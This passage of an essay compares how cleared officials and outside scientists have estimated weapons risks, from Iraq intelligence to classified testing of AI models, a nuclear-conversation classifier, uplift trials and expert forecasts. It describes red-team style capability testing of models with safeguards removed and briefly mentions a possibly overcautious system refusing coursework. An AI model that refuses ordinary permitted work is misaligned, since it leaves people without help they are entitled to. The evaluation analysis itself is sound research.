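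The claim about mobile laboratories came largely from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany and said he had worked on trucks that produced biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but it would not let American officers interview him. The CIA's weapons analysts trusted the reports, although some of the agency's operations officers had heard that he might be unreliable. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's story to the Security Council in February 2003. Outside scientists could do little to test it because they did not know who the source was or everything he had said.

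After the invasion, American and Kurdish forces found two trailers that seemed to match the description. A team of technical experts examined them for the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported on 27 May 2003 that the trailers were not for making biological weapons. The next day, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said in a published paper that they were. The experts' report stayed secret until Joby Warrick described it in the Washington Post in 2006.

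Three official inquiries then examined what had gone wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. It found that the tubes were for rockets and that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen for weather balloons. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the main judgements in the 2002 estimate. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It also concluded that Curveball had made up his story, which he admitted in 2011.

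The commission traced part of the error to an earlier one in the opposite direction. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than American intelligence had believed. Analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again, and they came to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. A similar fear of blame might make cleared experts overestimate what an AI model adds. The analysts' fear developed because cleared experts had missed a real hazard, so the direction of a group's bias can change with its most recent embarrassing mistake.

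Analysts on both sides of the dispute over the tubes held clearances, so access alone can't explain who was right. Experience with centrifuges probably helped the Energy Department's specialists, but expertise did not always help. The army's intelligence analysts who specialised in rockets wrongly told the other agencies that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. The commission criticised those analysts for failing to look up available information about similar rockets.

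### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011 two virologists, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, tried to publish separate experiments on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Each had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The US government worried that terrorists might copy the work. It asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of mostly university scientists. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments.

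Vogel (2013) studied how officials and scientists handled the case in *Expert Knowledge in Intelligence Assessments*. International Security's summary, *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, reports that the intelligence units responsible for assessing biological threats could not see the manuscripts or follow the board's discussions. The board controlled both and did most of the threat analysis. Intelligence agencies became involved only after the board issued its first recommendations.

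This reverses the usual division of knowledge. The scientists had read experiments that the analysts with clearances could not read. The analysts may have known which groups wanted biological weapons, a subject the scientists may have known little about. Hersman and Nelson describe a similar split between AI companies and governments.

The board also lacked important information. Its members read the manuscripts and spoke to Fouchier and Kawaoka, but they did not visit the laboratories or interview the researchers who had done most of the practical work. Vogel argues that they therefore could not judge how much tacit knowledge the experiments required, which they needed to know to judge whether a terrorist group could repeat them. Intelligence analysts were also unsure how far to trust the board, because critics accused it of conflicts of interest and of pursuing its own agenda.

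The board met again at the end of March 2012. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned both virologists and heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. They then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing the main parts of Fouchier's. Both papers came out within three months.

The scientists may have become less worried for reasons other than the classified briefing. Since the first vote, Fouchier had clarified that the airborne virus did not kill the ferrets, which some readers had misunderstood, and the board had heard more about the benefits of publishing. Michael Osterholm, a member who still opposed publishing Fouchier's work, complained in a letter that the briefing had been incomplete. The public record does not show how much the briefing changed anyone's vote.

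It is also unclear which vote was right. No one is known to have used the papers to make a weapon, but such an attack would be unlikely in any given decade even if publication had made it several times more likely. The case shows how unevenly the relevant knowledge was shared, but not whether the board or the intelligence agencies overestimated the risk.

### Who erred in which direction

In the disputes where the truth emerged, officials with classified evidence overestimated more often than they underestimated. But their largest error about the Soviet Union was an underestimate, and in the Iraq case some cleared specialists corrected others. The outsiders' worst mistakes, about the Soviet programme and the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, were underestimates. This record only loosely fits the idea that the two groups err in opposite directions. Meselson had seen the CIA's files on Sverdlovsk,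 so his mistake there is not a clear example of an uncleared expert missing a danger.

These cases are also a selected sample, since people remember them because the assessments were badly wrong or bitterly disputed. Overestimates and underestimates may also come to light at different rates. Suppose intelligence agencies overestimated ten foreign programmes and underestimated ten others. If inspections or invasions exposed eight of the overestimates, but defectors revealed only two of the underestimates, 80% of the known errors would be overestimates. The agencies would look strongly biased towards overestimating, even though they had erred equally often in each direction.

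Judging a state's hidden weapons programme also differs from judging how much a tool adds to a person's ability. Analysts who assessed Iraq or the Soviet Union had to work out what a government had already done and was trying to conceal, whereas an evaluator who estimates uplift has to predict what people could do, but can at least test the model. The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes is the most similar to an uplift assessment, because specialists had to judge whether a particular item would help to make a weapon. But nobody had to estimate how much Iraq's chance of success would have changed without the tubes.

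| Question in dispute | Officials with classified evidence | Outside scientists | What the later evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Yellow Rain a toxin weapon? | Too high | Right, after initial uncertainty | The yellow material was bee droppings |
| What caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak? | Right | Too low (Meselson, who had seen the CIA's evidence in 1980) | Spores escaped from a military site |
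| How many people died at Sverdlovsk? | Too high by 1986 | No clear separate estimate | At least 68 |
| How large was the Soviet programme? | Too low | Too low, by more (Meselson) | The largest in history |
| Were Iraq's tubes for centrifuges? | Most agencies too high; Energy Department specialists right | Some rightly doubted it | The tubes were for rockets |
| Did Iraq have mobile weapons laboratories? | Too high | Could not check the source | The source invented them |
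| Was it too dangerous to publish the bird flu papers? | Unknown | Unknown; the advisory board changed its mind | Still unsettled |

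## Classified testing of AI models and its outside critics

An AI model is easier to examine than a hidden weapons programme because evaluators can query it as often as they like. US government specialists with access to weapons secrets have been testing models this way since 2024. Most of their findings are secret, so outsiders have to judge the tests by their methods and by what officials and companies did afterwards.

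### The nuclear agency's tests of Claude

In April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing whether Anthropic's AI model Claude 3 Sonnet would help people develop nuclear weapons. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, and Axios reported that Anthropic believed this was a first for a leading AI model. The agency then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a pilot programme due to end in February 2025.

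In a secure environment, testers can ask about problems whose existence is secret and check the model's answers against classified records. This should help them recognise dangerous answers, but their informed questions might also make them overestimate the danger by leading the model to answers an ordinary user would never get. Comparing ordinary users with and without the model would help catch this error, but the public accounts of the tests mention no such comparison.

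Anthropic did not disclose the results of the pilot but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks. Smith did not say whether Claude had produced any.

### From secret findings to a filter

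After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, so the company could use some of the agency's conclusions without learning all the secrets behind them.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The agency could not show the company its secrets, and the company had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. The agency checked the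 classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

In the reported test, the filter caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, passed the other 5.2% as harmless, and did not flag any harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described these misses as harmless conversations marked harmful, but later corrected the mistake.

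When Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, the company was already using it on some real conversations. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump told federal agencies in late February 2026 to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. It is unclear whether the nuclear testing continued after that.

### What the 96% measures

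The three published figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. The filter missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts and made no other errors, so its overall error rate of 3.8% must equal 5.2% multiplied by the share of prompts that were concerning. If there were exactly 300 prompts, roughly 219 were concerning and 81 were harmless, and the filter missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

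Real conversations are very different from this mixture, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot how to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is concerning, and the filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. The table shows how the filter would classify a million conversations.

| Conversations | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 concerning | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 |

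Only about 9% of the flagged conversations would be concerning, even though the filter would be right 99.9% of the time. A filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. The assumed rate of false flags is compatible with the published result, because 81 harmless prompts are too few to reveal rare errors. Even a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 44% chance of classifying all 81 correctly.

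Once in use, the filter wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, because events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected these false alarms by adding a step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The filter also caught test queries from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. But the company reviews conversations that the filter has flagged, so it finds false alarms more easily than misses.

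None of these figures is an estimate of uplift. A user can ask a concerning question and get a useless answer, or get one important fact from a conversation that looks harmless. Even a perfect filter would only show that Anthropic can recognise the conversations that worry the agency. Because the agency set the standard for a correct label, the filter will reproduce any bias in the agency's judgement. If the agency worries too much about some subject, the filter will flag harmless conversations about it, and those flags will count as successes in the test.

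### Objections to the tests

Some critics think that AI companies exaggerate the danger. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists use an arms race and speculative "existential" risks as a pretext for discarding established safety thresholds, and it questions the efficacy of AI systems. A reader who accepts this might see top-secret testing partly as advertising, because it suggests that a chatbot is powerful enough to interest weapons designers. A company could gain from a high estimate of uplift if it wants to impress investors or officials, although it gains from a low one when it wants to release a model.

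The same critics think that lower safety standards endanger national security, so they accuse the industry of exaggerating some hazards and neglecting others. Hersman and Nelson make nearly the opposite complaint in TIME, that companies have too little classified data.

Anthropic says it does this work because models are becoming more capable and someone has to monitor what they can provide. It also acknowledges that an overcautious system might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework. Neither Anthropic nor the agency has claimed in these accounts that Claude could already help someone build a bomb. The charge of exaggeration is hard to tie to a particular estimate because they have not published one.

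Another objection is that outsiders cannot check the work, because they do not know what the testers asked, how Claude answered or which signs are on the agency's list. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That could bring some outside scrutiny, though only from firms with similar interests. But the lack of outside checks is no reason to think the tests err in one direction rather than the other.

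A sceptic can also object that Claude's training data limited what the tests could show. Commercial models are trained largely on public text. If Claude's training data contained no weapons secrets, it might have failed the agency's questions for that reason alone, whatever the quality of the questions. A reassuring result would then show little about a model trained on more relevant data.

The Nth Country Experiment weakens this objection, because its physicists made substantial progress on a weapon design using only public sources. A model that can combine public facts well enough might do the same without access to classified information. This ability changes quickly, and the two versions of Claude that the agency is known to have tested in 2024 are several generations old. But even a sound design would do little to help a group that could not obtain the nuclear material.

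Test results also depend on how skilled the testers are at using the model. A weapons designer who is new to it may get worse answers than an experienced user would. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 60 specialists, several of whom thought that AI developers and the nuclear community did not yet share a language, assumptions or incentives. They were mainly discussing the use of AI in commanding nuclear forces, but the same gap could lead cleared testers to underestimate a model's abilities.

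### The Commerce Department's testing unit

The US government's main office for testing AI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

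On 5 May 2026 the unit announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements, so all the major American developers were now taking part. The unit tests models for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government, gives feedback. The announcement does not give the number of evaluations that used classified information.

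Developers often give the unit versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This is sensible, because a determined user may find a way round the safeguards. But government testers and outside researchers may then be judging different versions of the same model. If officials rated a model as more dangerous than academics did, the reason might be that it answered the officials' questions and refused the academics', not that the officials had classified knowledge.

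Companies take part in the unit's testing voluntarily, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither they nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to act on its results. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, said that the unit had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political pressure could alter or mute its findings. If that pressure came from officials who favour the industry, it would probably lower published estimates of uplift, whereas critics usually expect government specialists' estimates to be too high.

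Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, is much larger. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the American unit's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times as much. The institute has found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that the companies list in their safety documents. It also has close ties to British intelligence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. These ties would make classified weapons testing possible, but there is no known public account of such testing in Britain.

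Some of the American unit's work is open to outsiders. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test developed with the unit, made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and that the best model scored 67%. The models often rated the seriousness of a question differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they recognised a possible misuse.

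DualChem measures a model's knowledge and caution, so it doesn't show what a person could do without the model. FedScoop describes uplift as help beyond the user's "existing knowledge base". By that standard, even a fact the user could look up in a minute would count. The government has not settled on a method for measuring uplift. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments, due in February 2027, on a first draft of guidance.

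### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to strengthen the government's computer systems against AI-assisted attacks and to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It also directs them to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

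*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would create a licence requirement. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

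The classified measurements cover only hacking, so the order does not directly improve estimates of uplift for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Hacking is also the easiest of these to test, because evaluators can build a practice network, let a model attack it and see whether the attack succeeds. Nobody can safely do the equivalent with a pathogen or a nuclear device, so estimates of weapons uplift depend much more on expert judgement, and a bias in that judgement would matter more.

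The order does not define a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find a problem. In August the White House announced it had finalised the voluntary framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. An outsider who disagreed with a decision would not know what standard the model had met or failed.

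In a related memorandum signed three days after the order, the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Respondents to the 2026 survey of national security practitioners complained that colleagues were judging AI by out-of-date models. Wider access could correct that problem, which is one likely source of underestimates.

### When officials and outsiders judged the same models

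No known published study has had cleared and uncleared experts judge the same model, or the same answers, for weapons uplift. The nearest case is a 2026 hacking test, in which Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tried Anthropic's Mythos model on classified government systems. An official told the Associated Press that the model had found weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (carried by NDTV as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*).

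Senator Mark Warner had described the result more dramatically at a hearing on 11 June, citing the head of the NSA as saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Finding a weakness is different from breaking in, so either Warner overstated the result or the anonymous official understated it. The public cannot tell which, because the test report is secret. If the official was right, people exaggerated the result as they passed it on, and the testers' own estimate may have been accurate.

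Later that month the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers, but said the concern behind the order did not justify it. More than 100 security specialists and executives then asked the government to reverse its decision. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

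The officials and the signatories may have disagreed very little about the models, and both may have been right. The test on classified systems showed what Mythos could do, while the letter compared it with other models that attackers could already use. Mythos could be far more useful to an attacker than no AI and only slightly more useful than those models.

This case is also poor evidence about clearances. The report does not say whether any of the signatories held one, and many had a reason to want access because they used AI models in their work. Transformer attributes the restriction to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the testing unit's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it. The restriction therefore does not show how dangerous the government's specialists thought the models were.

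In one biology case, outsiders were more alarmed than the AI companies. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes more than a dozen chatbot exchanges that researchers considered dangerous and gave to the New York Times. Anthropic replied that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act, and OpenAI said that one of the examples would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. The two sides had read the same answers and differed in employer rather than in access to secrets. Depending on which side was right, either the companies were underestimating uplift or the uncleared scientists were overestimating it.

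Anthropic and the NNSA could already make a proper comparison for nuclear weapons by asking physicists without clearances to label the same 300 or so invented prompts that the agency has checked. If, for example, the physicists labeled harmless 20 prompts that the agency considered concerning, and flagged 5 that it considered harmless, they would have flagged 15 fewer prompts than the agency overall. This would measure the gap between the groups without showing which was right. It would probably also understate the effect of classified knowledge, because the agency could share only prompts that were safe for Anthropic to see.

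Until someone runs such a test, the main clue to the agency's opinion is that it helped to build the filter. This is weak evidence that the agency found a serious danger, because a filter takes few resources to build and could be worth having for future models. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the tests revealed meaningful uplift. If the agency would have supported a filter 90% of the time after an alarming result and 60% after a reassuring one, learning of the filter should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 27%. OpenAI's reassuring judgement of o1 would not contradict an alarming result, since it concerned a different model.

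## Trials of AI assistance as a check on expert estimates

An uplift trial measures how well ordinary people do with and without an AI model, which the public accounts of the nuclear agency's tests leave out. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, then randomly assign some to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet and a model. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill and determination, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the model. The internet-only group provides the baseline, which an expert would otherwise have to guess.

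Researchers set harmless stand-in tasks or ask for written plans that nobody will carry out, and graders score the work without knowing which group produced it. The grader's opinions hardly matter when an instrument counts the living cells in a sample. But if a specialist has to judge whether a written plan would work, the trial still rests on an expert estimate and may have the same bias as the estimates it is meant to check.

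A trial can check experts' estimates of uplift only if someone records their predictions before the results come out. That has rarely happened.

### Trials of written plans

In an early classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots suggested possible pandemic pathogens to students within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have done as well.

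Two studies published in 2024 tested AI assistance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in accuracy over the internet alone, which was not statistically significant. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI models from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues give the RAND study's p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. Both studies used models that are now far out of date. No known published forecast preceded either study, so neither shows whether experts overestimated or underestimated the effect of AI assistance.

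Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial for Amazon, with 527 participants. They counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of its range, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new plans and for revised ones. Specialists judged the model's instruction to be expert standard in 69% of the chemical plans made with its help and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. An expert who looked only at the quality of the instruction would have rated the two hazards about equally.

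The graders formed two panels, one of technical specialists and the other of people who knew terrorism or organised crime, some from long careers in the military, intelligence or law enforcement. Both panels estimated each plan's chance of causing mass casualties, but the summary of results gives only the lower of their two averages, which was 2.6% for biological plans and 21% for radiological ones. Publishing both averages would allow a rough comparison between technical specialists and people with security backgrounds, but not between people with and without clearances, because the paper does not record clearance. They would also not show which panel was more accurate, because no one will carry out the plans.

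### What a high score on a written test means

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists on the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test. Individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by May 2026.

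The marking partly explains why the virologists scored so low. Test-takers have to pick out every correct statement in a list, and one mistake loses the whole question. If each question has five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets only 22% of the questions right, while someone who does so 85% of the time gets 44% right. With five statements per question, o3's 22-point lead would therefore come from an 11-point advantage on each statement.

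Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a June 2025 review of eight companies' tests, considers this test more informative than other common ones because its questions drew on tacit knowledge and could not be answered from the internet. It cautions that a model that fails a written test probably adds little danger, but one that passes may or may not help anyone in a laboratory. Models had by then passed most of the public tests, so those tests provided little reassurance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes a similar caution, and its scores cover only the text questions in a 279-question version of the test, leaving out 172 that require images.

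Epoch AI also found that companies revealed too little about their other tests for an outsider to interpret them. In one trial, Anthropic measured uplift against an internet baseline of 25% and treated five times that score as a sign of significant additional risk. That would be 125%, but the company did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. Four of the eight companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing about testing for biological risk. Epoch AI points out that companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find.

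These faults can bias an estimate in different directions. A company that skips a test may miss a hazard, while a reader who equates a high written score with laboratory skill may perceive a hazard that doesn't exist. Epoch AI concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger. It said that settling the matter would probably require trials in a physical laboratory.

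### Novices with AI on written tasks

A model that can answer a question correctly may still fail to help a user who does not know what to ask. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, giving novices eight sets of written and coding problems. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, each did the coding tasks either only with AI or only without it.

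Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high, or an increase of about 12 percentage points.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices who could consult them scored 25.3%. Many novices evidently failed to get the best available answer from the models, or didn't trust it.

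AI showed no benefit on one set of problems, a virology design task for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with it scored 53.4%, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the work of finding it, which a model might have helped with. An expert who assumes that amateurs could never find such a paper would expect much more uplift than one who assumes they already have it, even if both are right about the model.

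Zhang and colleagues' trial shows that models can help novices with written tasks. But they do not mention any forecasts of their results, so the trial doesn't show whether experts expected more or less help than the novices got.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of AI assistance. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and software blocked their access to AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using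 AI before learning which group they were in.

The participants worked alone, without protocols or teaching, on harmless tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff mixed the two groups' samples beforehand so that the people measuring them could not tell who had used AI.

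Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759).

Most of the other results were more favourable to AI. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

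After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all.

### What experts had predicted

This is the only trial with a substantial set of published forecasts. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had also made assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit. The table gives median forecasts, and its last two columns come from comparing the medians.

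| Source of estimate | Internet only | With AI | Uplift in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Hong and colleagues' planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |

Every row of estimates is too high, both for novices working alone and for novices with AI. Among the people surveyed, the virologists made the largest errors on both. They overestimated success with AI by about 35 points and success without it by 23, so they overestimated uplift by only about 11 points. The superforecasters were nearly right about success without AI but overestimated uplift by about 9 points.

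The virologists' error counts against the idea that biologists worry less than other experts about biological attacks because they know how often experiments fail. The virologists were the most optimistic forecasters about how beginners would do, which fits Gooding's observation that scientists stop noticing the skills they have mastered. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between their forecasts and the others were not statistically significant.

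The experts probably overestimated the difficulty of one task. Hong and colleagues had expected people without a teacher to struggle to grow cells, because the work depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier to this task than they had expected. The DNA and virus tasks were harder than either expert advice or pilot tests had suggested.

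Changes in the participants' own opinions may help explain the forecasts. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it came to think it less helpful. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. An expert who has read a model's test scores but never watched a beginner use it is in much the same position as the participants without AI.

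Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. As a group, these experts were willing to lower an alarming estimate, but the first survey had asked them how various results would change their minds, which may have made the actual results harder to ignore.

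### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

So few people finished the core tasks that two more successes in the AI group, six instead of four, would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Nearly two out of three such trials would therefore fail to detect a model that raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

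Help with an early task also has little effect on how many people finish when most fail later. In the internet group, 55.3% grew the cells and 6.6% finished everything, so about 12% of those who grew the cells went on to finish. In the AI group, 68.8% grew the cells. If that whole gap was real and AI did nothing for the other two core tasks, 8.2% of the AI group would have finished at the same 12% rate, or about one extra person out of 77.

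What the trial rules out depends on whether uplift is stated as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. A standard calculation from the counts puts the true uplift between about −10 and +7 percentage points, so the forecasters' median of 15 was clearly too high for these models and these users. As a ratio, their forecast was 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists' ratio of 1.33 almost matches the 1.32 that the pooled statistical model gives for the core tasks. A defender of the experts could say that they misjudged how hard the work is, but that the trial was too small to show they misjudged how much an AI model multiplies the chance of success.

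That defence has limits, because decisions depend on how many people succeed as well as on the ratio. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. This seems right for beginners using mid-2025 models, but the result is not evidence about trained biologists, who can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers.

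The stand-in tasks could also have biased the result in either direction. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so a real attempt would face obstacles that the participants did not. But eight weeks is short, and a determined person might spend much longer learning to use the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. METR (2026), a research group whose staff include one of the trial's authors, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

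### Wrong advice and newer models

Written tests and laboratory work can give opposite results because specialists write the tests, and their questions already contain the right technical terms and relevant details, which a novice at the bench has to supply. An error that loses one mark on a test can also make an experiment fail. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". On the DNA task, the models frequently named incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

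In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Better advice would change little if participants were held back only by a lack of practical skill, but if bad advice was also stopping them, a trial with today's models could come out differently.

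*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience to prevent it. The argument draws on the SecureBio scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. The cell-growing result supports it, since many beginners learned a skill that specialists expected them to struggle with. But more than nine in ten people in each group failed to finish three harmless tasks with everything they needed in the room, so the overall completion rate does not support it. The new study also did not test whether people given accurate advice succeed at the bench.

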